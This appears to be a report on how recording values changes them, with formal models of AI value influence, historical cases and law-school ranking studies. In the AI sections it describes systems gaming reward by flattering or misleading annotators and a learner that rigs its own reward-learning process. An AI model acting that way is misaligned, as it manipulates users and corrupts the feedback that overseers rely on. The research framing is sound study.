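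A system that optimises only for someone's initial preferences can still change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will hate it if he becomes one. A system that maximises the fulfilment of his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although as a poet he scores every step at −10.

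### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and worked out the best policy under each in a few examples. The table gives their results for Bob, over at least three steps, and for Derek.

| Objective | Who scores the actions | Bob, starting as a sceptic | Derek, starting with his ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
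| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person now, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
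| Privileged | One self that the developer selects | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every possible self, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Each of the eight objectives either permitted influence that most people would object to or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. The last objective, their own proposal, allows some influence. In their example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may push Taylor either way. In real disagreements, a person's past and future selves probably seldom all agree that staying the same is the worst outcome.

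Final reward restricts influence the least. A single step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, because as a believer he would score the conversion at 100, whereas Bob left alone would score that outcome at only 10. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, because annotators judge an answer after it has influenced them. A model can then score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. This rewards influence on the annotators, who supply the score, but not directly on the users who later read similar answers. The resemblance is loose, since Carroll and colleagues also list RLHF under myopic reward and say that each match depends on simplifying assumptions.

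Their most important example for judging value change may be Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10; once energised, she scores them at 100 and −100. Bob's scores are the same, yet many people who object to converting him would be glad to see Diana nudged, or at least be unsure about it. No rule that considers only the scores and the transitions can permit one and forbid the other. A reason to treat the two cases differently has to come from outside the model, perhaps from Ammann's question of how far the person could have stopped or redirected the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later versions could let people score the change itself, which their formalism does not allow directly.

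The model also does not separate values from beliefs. It defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available technique would learn from them at that time, so the function mixes their preferences with their beliefs and passing moods. Bob the believer may care about truth and safety as much as he did before but be wrong about who threatens them. An influence incentive is therefore an incentive to change how people evaluate a system's actions, and changing their values is only one way to do that.

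### Steering the record without changing anyone

A system can also raise its score by influencing the record of people's values without changing the values themselves. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what to aim for while acting on what they have learned. It compares such a system to a child who settles on a career by asking one parent. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal, which brings a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so a child who maximises the eventual reward will ask the mother.

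Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable because the learner's choices affect which goal it can expect to end up with. In an unriggable process, no strategy shifts that expectation. They also define a stricter condition, under which a process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts that the learner can discover but not alter. This would be true if the parents always agreed and the child only had to find out what they thought.

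Rigging can lead to waste. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career follows. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking makes things worse by the standards of both careers. In a simulated version, the researchers set both parents to answer "doctor", and the learning algorithm settled on asking neither. Until it asked, it counted half the banker's reward, so it went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own accounting but −0.1 by the correct reward function.

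In these examples the parents never change their minds. Something similar could happen at a company that collected ratings only from people who kept using its chatbot. As dissatisfied users left, the average rating would rise, and a researcher might conclude that the chatbot had changed users' minds when only the group of people giving ratings had changed.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy, in which the developer tells the system to maximise the reward that people would have written down if nobody had ever switched it on. The system cannot change what people would have written, although it may struggle to estimate it. Like the natural-shifts objective, the remedy has the drawback of giving no weight to anything people come to value through using the system, even when they are glad of the change. It is also hard to reconcile with letting people correct the system. Armstrong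 and colleagues conclude that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so preventing rigging requires developers to settle a great deal in advance. Developers who expect to make mistakes about values will be reluctant to do that.

### What repetition does to a small error

The problems so far come largely from what a system maximises. A record of people's values could also weaken a value without any optimiser, if people drift toward what was recorded. The numbers below are this report's own illustration, chosen for easy arithmetic and not estimated from data.

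Suppose a doctor gives tact a weight of 0.5, but her hospital's rating form captures tact only partly. Each time the hospital records her values, the recorded weight for tact is 40% lower than her current one. She then moves her weight 10% of the way toward the recorded weight.

If the hospital records her values once, the record stands at 0.3 and stays there. Her weight falls toward it, and after *n* rounds it is

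$$w_n = 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9^n$$

If the hospital makes a new record every round, the record is always 40% below wherever she has got to. She moves a tenth of the way toward it, so she loses 4% of her remaining weight each time:

$$w_n = 0.5 \times 0.96^n$$

Her weight can fall arbitrarily close to zero. But if something also pulls it back up, such as seeing patients look upset when she is blunt, and it recovers 4% of the distance to 0.5 each round, it settles at 0.25, where the loss and the recovery are equal.

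| | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded once | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Recorded every round | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Recorded every round, with recovery | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Repetition and recovery matter more here than the size of the first error. If the form missed only 20% but the hospital used it every round, by round 23 the doctor's weight would fall below that of someone whose values a worse form had recorded once. Without recovery, a better form only slows the loss. With recovery, the loss stops and the form's quality affects where her weight settles, which would be 0.33 with a 20% error instead of 0.25.

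The three cases also differ by at most 0.04 after ten rounds, so a short study could easily fail to distinguish a harmless dip from a steady decline. Recovery might come from events like those in the earthquake case, where each new earthquake reminded residents of what the official magnitudes left out.

For AI, the repeated case resembles a company training each new model on fresh judgments from people who have been using the previous one. The illustration assumes that people drift toward such a record.

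### Personal assistants and changing norms

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, all at Google DeepMind, 2026) models a whole population using similar elements. By default, the simulation has 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, and runs for 10,000 steps. A person's values are a point *V* in a 60-dimensional space, and the assistant holds an estimate of them, *M*. A third point, *E*, represents the values that would best suit current social conditions, and it drifts slowly and sometimes jumps.

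For one person without social contacts or random variation, the model comes down to two rules:

$$\dot{V} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V) \qquad \dot{M} = \lambda(V - M)$$

The dots mean rates of change. The person learns from experience, which moves her toward *E* at rate *w*. The assistant pulls her toward its estimate, *M*, with strength *α*, and updates that estimate at rate *λ*. Because *M* is a running average of her past values, the assistant always pulls her toward what she used to value. The full model adds a pull toward the average of her social contacts and a little random exploration.

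When social conditions change at a steady speed, she trails behind them by that speed multiplied by

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}$$

With the default settings of 0.1 for *α* and *λ* and 0.05 for *w*, she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without an assistant. Raising the assistant's pull to 0.5 and leaving the other settings at their defaults increases the lag to 120 steps. Making the assistant learn five times as fast, again from the defaults, reduces the lag to 24 steps.

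Lock-in appears when the pull is strong and the update is slow. After a sudden change in conditions, recovery times rose sharply where *α* was above 0.25 and *λ* below 0.1. People in this position may see no reason to stop using the assistant, because in the model their use depends on how well it matches them, and it still matches them when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. However, "lock-in" is a somewhat strong term for the basic model, since they also prove that every disturbance in it eventually dies away. Even a person in the worst region eventually changes, though very late.

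Developer-defined values have a more lasting effect. In an extension of the model, the assistant's estimate is a compromise between the user's values and a fixed point *C*, which represents a company's constitution. If *k* is the weight of the constitution, the user feels a constant pull toward *C* of strength

$$\alpha \times \frac{k}{\lambda + k}$$

Tomašev and colleagues apply this to two groups whose circumstances suit opposite values, +1 and −1, with the constitution at 0. If the groups have no contact with each other, *k* is 0.1 and everything else is at its default, the pull toward the constitution is 0.05, as strong as the pull of experience. The groups then settle at +0.5 and −0.5. The two pulls balance as in the doctor example, with experience in place of recovery. The difference between the groups stays halved for as long as the pull toward the constitution lasts. Studies that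 measure diversity among users can test this prediction.

A real constitution may not act like a single point. A document that tells a model to present several views, or to help people reason for themselves, might not pull users in any particular direction. Tomašev and colleagues think that principles tied to different contexts could reduce the effect.

Other conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues prove that in a steadily changing environment a stronger pull always makes the outcome worse. But in their basic model an assistant can influence its user's values only by pulling her backwards. It never tells her anything about the world that would help her adapt, which is a large part of why people use assistants. The model also treats whatever values society is moving toward as the right ones. They acknowledge that if society were abandoning human rights,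 an assistant that kept people attached to their old values might protect them. They propose an assistant that loosens its pull when the user falls behind, but this requires measuring how far her values are from the ones she ought to have, and they concede that developers would have to rely on proxies.

Models like these can show that an effect is possible and under what conditions, but not how large it is. Carroll and colleagues present their examples only as proofs that failures exist. If Bob the believer had scored conspiracy content at 5 instead of 100, converting him would never have been worthwhile. Tomašev and colleagues chose their default settings without estimating them from data, and a step in their simulation has no fixed length, so a lag of 40 steps might mean 40 days or 40 years. To estimate the size of the effect, researchers would have to measure how far people move toward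 a record each time they encounter it and how far they move back afterwards.

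## Historical cases: states that made people and land easier to read

States have recorded people and property for centuries, much longer than any study of AI users could cover. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), argues that early modern rulers knew very little about who their subjects were, where they lived or what they owned. Officials therefore tried to make society more legible by arranging people and places so that a distant administrator could record and compare them. Legibility made it easier to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and prevent revolts.

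Scott compares this with beekeeping. In an old straw hive the comb followed no regular pattern, and taking the honey often meant destroying the colony. A modern hive holds the comb in removable frames, so the beekeeper can inspect the colony and take only the honey it can spare. The bees still make honey, but inside a structure that suits the beekeeper. Scott thinks officials often did something similar with their records. They first described a forest or a village in simplified terms, then used their power to make the real one fit the description. Whether the people involved also came to care about different things varies from case to case.

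### German forests

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a wood shortage and wanted to know how much timber their forests could supply each year. *Seeing Like a State* describes how Johann Gottlieb Beckmann counted the trees on a sample plot. His assistants walked through it side by side, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour. Each assistant had started with a known number of nails, so the nails left over showed how many trees of each size the plot contained. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size would hold, and foresters compiled tables for estimating the yield of a whole forest.

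The tables left out everything except timber. Villagers fed leaves to their animals, made medicines from bark and roots, and used the woods for grazing, hunting and worship. Foresters then made real forests more like the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows.

The new forests did very well for a long time. A crop of trees could take eighty years to mature, and the first crop of Norway spruce was so profitable that foresters made little effort to bring back mixed woodland. The second crop often grew badly. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, production fell by 20 to 30%. The first crop had apparently lived off fertility that the old forest had built up, and the foresters had helped make the soil thinner and poorer by clearing away dead wood.

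The landscape changed, but villagers' behaviour changed less than the foresters had planned. Guards could not police large forests, so people kept grazing animals and taking firewood. If anyone's values changed, it was probably the foresters'. Scott writes that the orderly forest "quickly became a powerful aesthetic". Foresters had introduced straight rows for convenience, but neatness became the sign of a well-managed forest. Inspectors might review the trees like troops on parade, and a guard whose section looked untidy could expect trouble.

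This resembles value capture, with neatness as the equivalent of the step count. But a guard who tidied his section before an inspection may have cared only about keeping his job, so the evidence is better for the inspectors than for the guards. Even the inspectors may have liked neatness only because they took it as a sign of a high yield, which it was for about the first eighty years. Foresters who kept defending their straight rows after learning that pure stands of spruce were failing would be stronger evidence.

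### Land registers and a tax on windows

To tax land plot by plot, a state needs a map and a register that names an owner for each plot. Customary arrangements rarely fit such a register. Scott describes an imaginary but realistic village in Southeast Asia that redistributes its cropland among families every seven years. After the main harvest, anyone may graze animals on the fields. When a storm brings down a family's tree, the family keeps the trunk, the neighbours take the branches, and any poorer villager may take the leaves and twigs.

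A register with one owner per plot omits most of these rights, and they may disappear once courts enforce the register. In colonial India, the British gave full ownership of land, including the right to sell and bequeath it, to the people who paid the land tax. Millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost their customary access to the land.

In Russia the record had less effect. A household in a village such as Novoselok might farm ten to fifteen narrow strips scattered over different kinds of land, which spread the risk of a bad harvest. Villagers found the system simple, but tax officials could not tell who farmed what. Under the Stolypin Reform of the early twentieth century, surveyors replaced Novoselok's strips with seventeen separate farmsteads. In many other places villagers obstructed the reform. Some registered a consolidated farm but went on farming their old strips.

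The Russian reformers hoped that a new property system would change peasants' values as well as the boundaries of their land. They reasoned that a peasant with his own plot would suddenly want to get rich, organise his household into an efficient workforce and take up scientific farming. The villagers who consolidated their land only on paper are evidence against this prediction, though they hardly tried the new system.

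A French tax shows more clearly how a record can change behaviour without changing values. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count without going inside. To lower their tax, peasants built and renovated their homes with as few openings as possible, and Scott says the harm to their health lasted for more than a century. It is hard to believe that they had come to like dark, airless rooms.

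### Permanent surnames

Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no hereditary surname. Neighbours could manage with a first name and perhaps a description, such as a man's trade or the hill he lived on. English tax collectors needed more, because about 90% of the men on their rolls might share six names: John, William, Thomas, Robert, Richard and Henry. Clerks added a second name and made one up if the man offered none. Many people probably never knew what the clerk had written.

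These names became part of ordinary life when people had a use for them. After Edward I changed the rules for inheriting land, an eldest son could support his claim by using his father's surname. Contact with officials seems to have mattered in Tuscany too. In a 1427 tax census, a third of households in Florence gave a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside.

In the Philippines, the Spanish governor Narciso Clavería tried to do the same thing by decree. In 1849 he ordered Filipinos to take permanent surnames from a catalogue of personal names and words for things like plants, animals and minerals. Local officials each received a few pages of the alphabetical list, so whole towns ended up with surnames beginning with the same letter. Clavería told teachers to forbid pupils to use any other surname and officials to reject documents without the new ones. The registers were supposed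 to note people's previous names but rarely did, which made it very hard to trace older property and tax records. Some families kept their earlier names, such as Magsaysay and Macapagal, but by the twentieth century the vast majority of Filipinos used the names Clavería had chosen.

At first the change was mostly in expression, because people gave one name to officials and used another at home. Scott imagines that English people lived with two names for a long time. Many of their descendants would now be upset to lose a surname that a clerk invented to collect a tax. If so, an attachment formed without anyone having to change their mind, since children grew up with the name and the people who remembered life without it died. A study that followed the same individuals for a few years would miss this kind of change. The case is a limited example of a reflexive effect, though, because nothing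 suggests that people who became attached to their names also came to share the state's interest in making them easy to tax.

### Caste in the colonial census

Caste affects whom people marry, what work they do and how they worship, so a record that changed caste might come closer to changing their values. The English word covers both *jatis*, several thousand groups whose members marry among themselves, and *varnas*, the broad ranks in Sanskrit religious texts, such as priests or warriors. H. H. Risley, superintendent of the 1901 census of India, told provincial officials to consult committees of Indians and list jatis by ritual rank. In Bengal, the question of rank caused so much jealousy that some committees could not reach a decision.

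Caste associations began to petition the census authorities for more honourable names. *The Origins of Identity Politics* (Lee, 2015) found such petitions from about 16% of larger Hindu castes in 1901 and about 31% in 1931, although officials had stopped ranking castes after 1901. Groups that wanted a higher status also adopted practices associated with the upper castes, such as wearing a sacred thread and discouraging widows from remarrying. A widow who stayed single gave up much more than a petitioner did, but we can't tell from this whether she shared the value or gave in to her family.

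Lee notes that many scholars attribute the rise of caste politics in this period to the colonial state. But castes had copied high-status customs before the British arrived, and the British were not the first to count people by caste. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, a minister in the kingdom of Marwar counted households by caste between 1658 and 1664. Lee found that petitions were most common among groups with middling literacy. These groups had enough educated members to organise a campaign, whereas leaders from the most literate groups could gain influence without appealing to caste. He thinks the census would probably have become political even without Risley, although Risley made it more central to the campaigns.

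Lee also thinks most members of a caste probably never heard of the petitions made on their behalf. In one caste association, six of the ten officers were big landlords or lawyers. A petition is therefore good evidence of what a small elite wanted, and the elite may have wanted respect long before they could ask for it through a census.

Classification might affect people more deeply, according to the philosopher Ian Hacking. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he argues that people may change in response to being classified, so that the classification no longer fits them and experts have to revise it. He calls this the looping effect. One of his examples is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. Patients at first had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, having so many had become an expected symptom,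 and therapists were encouraging patients to reveal more. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for people with the diagnosis, as there were for gay people, but in 1991 he visited one.

Hacking argues that by 1985 the diagnosis offered people a way to understand themselves and live with others that had not existed in 1955. His claim does not depend on whether the disorder was real. He applies the same idea to high-functioning autism, although he has no doubt that people had these traits before doctors named them. Such a change in self-understanding may or may not change a person's values. Someone who learns that she is autistic may stop blaming herself for finding parties difficult while still caring about her friends exactly as before.

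Influence ran both ways in the Indian census, as Hacking describes. Risley's officials ranked the castes, the castes petitioned, and by 1931 national policy was to print a caste's old and new names together. Hacking also expects some people to resist and take control of their own classification, as gay people did. In 1931, activists from groups that other Hindus treated as untouchable asked the census in Madras, Mysore and Hyderabad to stop counting each group separately. They wanted common names such as Adi-Dravida, which presented them as the original inhabitants of South India, enslaved by later invaders. If ordinary members came to feel loyal to this wider group, their values changed in one respect, but a petition doesn't show that they did.

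### Changing caste for land in Punjab

A law in colonial Punjab makes it possible to estimate how many people changed their recorded caste. British officials feared that farmers who lost their land to moneylenders would revolt, in a province where the army recruited heavily. The Punjab Alienation of Land Act, which took effect in June 1901, therefore created a list of "agricultural castes" whose members could sell or mortgage land only to one another. Chaudhary and Swamy (2018) found in *A Policy of Credit Disruption* that the law reduced lending against land. The government later also used the list to decide who could receive newly irrigated land. Anyone outside the listed castes who wanted land had a strong reason to claim to belong to one.

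Cassan (2013), in *Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, looked for these claims in census figures from 1881 to 1921. Before the law, the agricultural castes had grown more slowly than the others. Afterwards they grew faster, and the difference between the two growth rates shifted by about eight percentage points a decade. Epidemics killed millions of people in these years and might have affected some castes more than others, so Cassan compared the British districts with the neighbouring Princely States, which suffered the same epidemics but were not subject to the law. He found the shift only in the British districts, and calculated that the effects of migration and better living conditions were too small to explain it.

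Each person who switches caste makes one group smaller and the other larger, so the difference in growth counts that person twice. The two groups were about the same size, so roughly half of the eight-point difference, or four points a decade, came from people leaving the non-agricultural castes. Over two decades, that is about 8% of their members. Cassan's more exact calculation gives 7.5%, or 656,177 people.

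Cassan calls this manipulation and says that he cannot infer a change of identity from his data. The timing supports him, since the switching began when access to land came to depend on caste. But the census had no connection with the officials who enforced the land law, so nobody could obtain land by giving a census taker a false caste. Some people may have been keeping their story consistent, while others may already have been living as members of their new caste, with children who might have known no other. Population totals don't show how many people were in each group.

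The same figures show that after twenty years, more than nine in ten of those with something to gain still reported their old caste. Some may have been too attached to it to give it up, but others probably thought nobody would believe them, and the administration was trying to stop false claims.

### Useful records and selected failures

Official records can also serve the people they describe, which Scott's cases can obscure. In *The right of registration*, the historian Simon Szreter describes how English parishes kept registers of baptisms, marriages and burials from 1538. Ordinary people could use them to prove their age and descent and so defend their claims to property. The registers also helped parishes settle disputes about who should support a poor person. Szreter argues that the resulting system of poor relief is an important reason England stopped having famine deaths in the seventeenth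 century, well before the rest of Europe. In the nineteenth century, officials used records of births and deaths to direct spending on public health.

According to History & Policy (2013), the state probably introduced the parish registers partly to weaken the property rights of religious nonconformists. But the English used the registers to help them get two things they already wanted, secure property and help in hard times, without any change in their values.

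Scott accepts much of this. He credits the network of hospitals that report to the US Centers for Disease Control with the discovery of AIDS and toxic shock syndrome, and says that simplified records are as vital to welfare and freedom as to tyranny. In 1941 the statistics office in Nazi-occupied Amsterdam drew a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents, which helped the authorities round up the city's Jews and deport 65,000 of them. Scott points out that officials could in principle have used the same information to feed these residents. In his view, a full-scale disaster also requires planners with excessive faith in their ability to redesign society, an authoritarian state and a public too weak to resist.

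A more serious difficulty is that Scott chose his cases to explain why certain grand schemes failed, so his book cannot show how often such schemes fail. The same problem affects the question of values, because historians are more likely to study a register that transformed a village than one that went unused. Even very ambitious records can have little effect. History & Policy describes how South Africa's government built huge information systems to enforce racial segregation, but kept only weak control because it couldn't manage its own paperwork.

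Historians can follow a chain of events over several generations, as with the spruce forests. They usually cannot say what would have happened otherwise, because they have no comparison case, such as a similar state that counted its trees but left its forests alone. They also know much more about what people did and signed than about their private values. Cassan could use the Princely States to estimate what would have happened without the law, but he had no evidence of anyone's private values.

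A modern study of land titles does better on both counts. In *The Formation of Beliefs*, Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky studied a settlement on the outskirts of Buenos Aires where some squatters received legal titles and others did not, for reasons unrelated to the squatters. Those with titles reported beliefs more favourable to free markets, such as the belief that money is important for happiness. This is close to what the Russian reformers had expected of peasants with their own plots. The squatters also had no obvious incentive to give researchers these answers, so the answers are better evidence about values than the castes people claimed in Punjab.

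But a title also protects the owner from eviction and lets her sell or bequeath the land, so her new outlook may come from having property rather than from being listed in a register. She may also have learned from experience how much easier life is with some wealth. In that case she has a new belief about money but may still want the same things from life.

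## Field studies of rankings

Nguyen's main evidence that value capture happens comes from American law schools. U.S. News & World Report began ranking them annually in 1990, and the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder later studied how the rankings had changed legal education. Some staff still remembered how their schools had worked before the rankings. U.S. News published the only ranking with much influence on law schools, and it covered all of the roughly 185 accredited ones, whereas in other professions it ranked only the top 25 or 50 schools.

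Their article *Rankings and Reactivity*, published in the American Journal of Sociology in 2007, takes its title from reactivity, people's tendency to change their behaviour because someone is measuring, observing or evaluating them. They conducted 136 open-ended interviews in two waves, covering 70 law schools. They also spoke briefly to applicants at an admissions fair and followed an online forum for a school year. They chose interviewees for variety and asked each to suggest others, so their percentages describe the interviewees and not law schools in general.

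### One score for unlike schools

In the early 2000s, reputation among academics and lawyers made up 40% of a law school's U.S. News score. Another 25% depended on how selective the school was, mainly its students' grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. Graduates' jobs and bar exam results made up 20%, and spending and other resources the remaining 15%. U.S. News chose these weights itself. Combining these measures into one score is an example of what Espeland and Sauder call commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on one scale. A school that trains public-interest lawyers for poor communities has different aims from one that trains corporate lawyers, but the scale shows only a difference in their scores.

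Most schools' scores were close together, so a trivial change could move a school several places. Sauder and Lancaster (2006) calculated in *Do Rankings Matter?* that about 68% of top-50 schools changed rank in an average year.

The other mechanism in the 2007 article is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it. If a school slips a few places by chance and strong applicants go elsewhere as a result, the school ends up with weaker students. This can happen without anyone's values changing, because the applicants may want what they always wanted and have been misled about where to find it. Commensuration is more likely to affect values because it influences which differences between schools people notice, much as Nguyen says very explicit values do.

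### How the schools responded

Law schools moved resources, redefined jobs and gamed the ranking. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007), a longer account for the Law School Admission Council, quotes a dean who discovered that a promotional magazine took up one employee's whole job and cost more than $100,000 a year. Many administrators said that other schools' brochures usually went into the bin unread, but they kept sending their own in case one or two people who answered the reputation survey noticed them. Schools also offered scholarships to applicants with high LSAT scores, and four admissions deans agreed that these had almost entirely replaced need-based scholarships.

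Careers offices shifted their attention from advising students to raising the employment figures. Admissions staff lost some of their freedom to judge an applicant as a whole. Academe's *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*, a review of Espeland and Sauder's later book, recounts how a dean fired a careers director after their school fell from 36th to 38th.

The acting president of the Association of American Law Schools published a list of strategies for gaming rankings in 2002. Some schools encouraged weak candidates to apply, because rejecting them made the school look more selective. Others temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates, who then counted as employed.

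Most administrators seem to have done all this without coming to value a high rank for its own sake. Fewer than 5% of those interviewed favoured the rankings, although the researchers had looked for supporters. In 2005, 173 of 181 deans signed a letter to LSAT registrants that criticised the rankings. Administrators who complained about the cost of brochures named other things the money could have bought, such as a new teacher or library books. They said they went along with the rankings because applicants, employers and university presidents took notice of rank. One dean told new students, "if we ever got out of the fourth tier, I would be nervous", and said they should be proud that their school was near the bottom because it took chances on people and sent many of them into public service.

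These statements are not conclusive, because nearly everyone in the profession scorned the rankings and a dean risked little by joining in. Brochures aren't conclusive either, because a dean who had come to believe in the ranking would send the same ones as a dean who feared the trustees. Reactions to bad news may be more revealing. A dean who was visiting another school when that school dropped into the bottom tier called the news "completely demoralizing to the faculty". Professors who thought the ranking worthless might still have worried about recruitment and funding, but it sounds as though some also felt judged by it.

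Even critics welcomed some of the changes. Several deans admitted that they should have been asking all along where their graduates found work. The ranking had drawn their attention to something they thought important on reflection.

Values in the profession may also have shifted as new people replaced those who left. Sauder and Espeland noticed that newer deans were less hostile to the rankings. Hiring committees had begun to ask candidates how they would deal with the school's rank, which favours people who accept this as part of the job. In Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder (2021), *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, Sauder recalls that people who were good at managing the numbers were taking over certain posts. He wonders whether deans now question the rankings less, but says researchers would have to check. A group can become attached to something in this way without any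 individual changing their mind, as with European surnames.

Business schools, by comparison, appear in five or six influential rankings that often disagree. In 30 interviews, their administrators described the same shifting of resources and gaming, but small changes in rank mattered less to them and they were more relaxed about rankings. This fits the idea that restating a value has more effect when everyone receives the same version. However, business school deans may simply be more comfortable with market measures.

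### How far applicants followed the ranking

Sauder and Lancaster tested whether applicants paid attention to rank. They used admissions data from 1996 to 2003 to compare each school with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything that stayed constant, such as location or long-standing reputation. The table gives their estimates for schools in the top 50.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of rising one place |
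|---|---|
| Applications received | About 19 more |
| Share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or above | 0.13 percentage points higher |
| Share of applicants the school accepted | 0.20 points lower |
| Share of accepted applicants who enrolled | 0.18 points higher |

These effects are real but modest. If a school rose ten places, about two more of every hundred accepted applicants would enrol. Larger moves were followed by more noticeable changes. The University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd to 43rd in the 1997 ranking, and its applications then dropped by nearly 20%, from 1,915 to 1,536, while applications to the average top-tier school fell 9%. The number of applicants with high LSAT scores fell from 614 to 444.

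The applicants' response also influenced later rankings. When the share of a school's applicants with high scores rose by one percentage point, the school gained about half a place. Multiplying the two estimates gives the share of a change in rank that comes back through this route:

$$0.13 \times 0.47 \approx 0.06$$

A school that fell ten places would therefore lose roughly another 0.6 of a place. The calculation is rough because it combines estimates from separate statistical models, and it leaves out donors, teachers and employers. Even so, the effect is much weaker than the "vicious cycle" that one administrator described. Reputation may not have added much to the loop, since an earlier study by Richard Schmalbeck found that a fall in rank did not lower a school's score in the next year's reputation survey. The danger was greater for a school on the border between two tiers, the broad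 bands into which U.S. News divided the list. Being in the top tier brought a school about 125 more applications than being in the second.

More recent research has found even weaker effects. In *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, Frye and Ryan compared changes in law schools' ranks with changes in applicants' preferences the following year. They inferred those preferences from where students with the best grades and test scores enrolled over a decade, according to Bloomberg Government's *U.S. News Law School Rankings Aren't Useful Anymore to Applicants* (2024). The correlation was very weak at best and often slightly negative. Frye and Ryan conclude that law schools can safely ignore the rankings.

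That conclusion goes further than the result supports. Most yearly changes in rank are close to random, and an applicant may sensibly ignore them while still relying on the overall order. The legal blog Credit Slips, in *Law School Rankings* (2022), drew the more limited conclusion from a study of all law school applications between 1989 and 2017 that students did care about rank, but mainly when choosing among the very top schools.

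### Whether applicants made the ranking their own standard

Only limited evidence suggests that rank came to dominate applicants' own judgment of schools, as value capture requires. Sauder and Espeland's interviews with 93 prospective students lasted only three to five minutes each. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the influence of U.S. News at 3.22 on average, just ahead of other guidebooks at 3.01 and well ahead of their parents at 2.18.

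The online forum had 118 threads about rankings in eight months. Its users routinely talked about schools in terms of U.S. News tiers, and the researchers thought many users were uncritical of the rankings. But users also argued about whether the rankings were accurate, and some asked whether to accept a scholarship from a lower-ranked school, so they were still weighing rank against other things they wanted.

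In interviews from the early 1990s with 37 students at one leading law school, more than 70% named its rank among their top three reasons for choosing it. Students also said they paid attention to rank because it would affect their job prospects. A 2004 survey of law firms supports this belief, since about 84% of respondents had used the U.S. News rankings. The law professor Russell Korobkin argues that rankings help the best students and the best employers find each other, whether or not the order is accurate. If he is right, even applicants who think the ranking is inaccurate have good reason to follow it.

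The closest thing to value capture in these interviews comes from an associate dean who dealt with unhappy students. The dean said some had picked the school because it was in the top ten and "forgot all their other values that were operating". Their unhappiness fits Nguyen's argument that borrowed values tend to suit people badly. It also suggests that they still held the forgotten values, since otherwise the school would not have disappointed them. But this is one administrator's interpretation, from a group that mostly disliked the rankings.

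In Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026), the legal journalist David Lat says that some 30 years earlier he looked at the U.S. News list and went to the highest-ranked law school that had admitted him, which was Yale. Rank dominated that decision, but he now advises students not to treat it as the only thing that matters. So he either never adopted rank as a lasting standard or later gave it up.

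Many applicants may have had no earlier standard for the rankings to replace. Administrators complained that most applicants knew nothing about the schools they applied to. Such an applicant might form her first idea of a good law school by reading the rankings, and her preference would then be a constructed one.

Neither interviews nor admissions data can establish whether rankings change what applicants value. Interviews record the reasons people give, and applicants may not know how much a ranking has influenced them. In admissions data, a student who wants a good job looks the same as one who wants prestige for its own sake. Researchers could separate these motives by studying choices in which rank has no practical use, such as a retired person's choice of a law course taken for pleasure, or by following applicants until their careers no longer depend on where they studied. Lat reports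 hearing lawyers disparage a colleague's law school decades after the colleague graduated. These lawyers seem to value a school's prestige after it has stopped being useful, but lawyers were snobbish about law schools long before 1990, so rankings may not be the cause.

### Governments without a material reward

Incentives can explain most of what deans and applicants did, because jobs and money depend on a law school's rank. They explain less in the case Sally Engle Merry studied, the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, because a higher rank brought governments no concrete reward. The index is therefore a more likely example of value capture than the law school ranking.

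Governments can still have practical reasons to care about their rank. A minister may want a good headline, or fear that the opposition will use a bad one. Governments also wanted longer lives and better schools before anyone ranked them, so those seeking a higher rank may be pursuing the same aims and reporting progress in a new way. Stronger evidence that rankings change values would come from cases where rank and the older aims conflict. For example, a government might spend money on something the index counts and neglect something the index omits, such as political freedom, that its officials once thought more important. Even then, those officials might have been replaced by others with different priorities rather than changed their minds.

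### The boycott of 2022 and its aftermath

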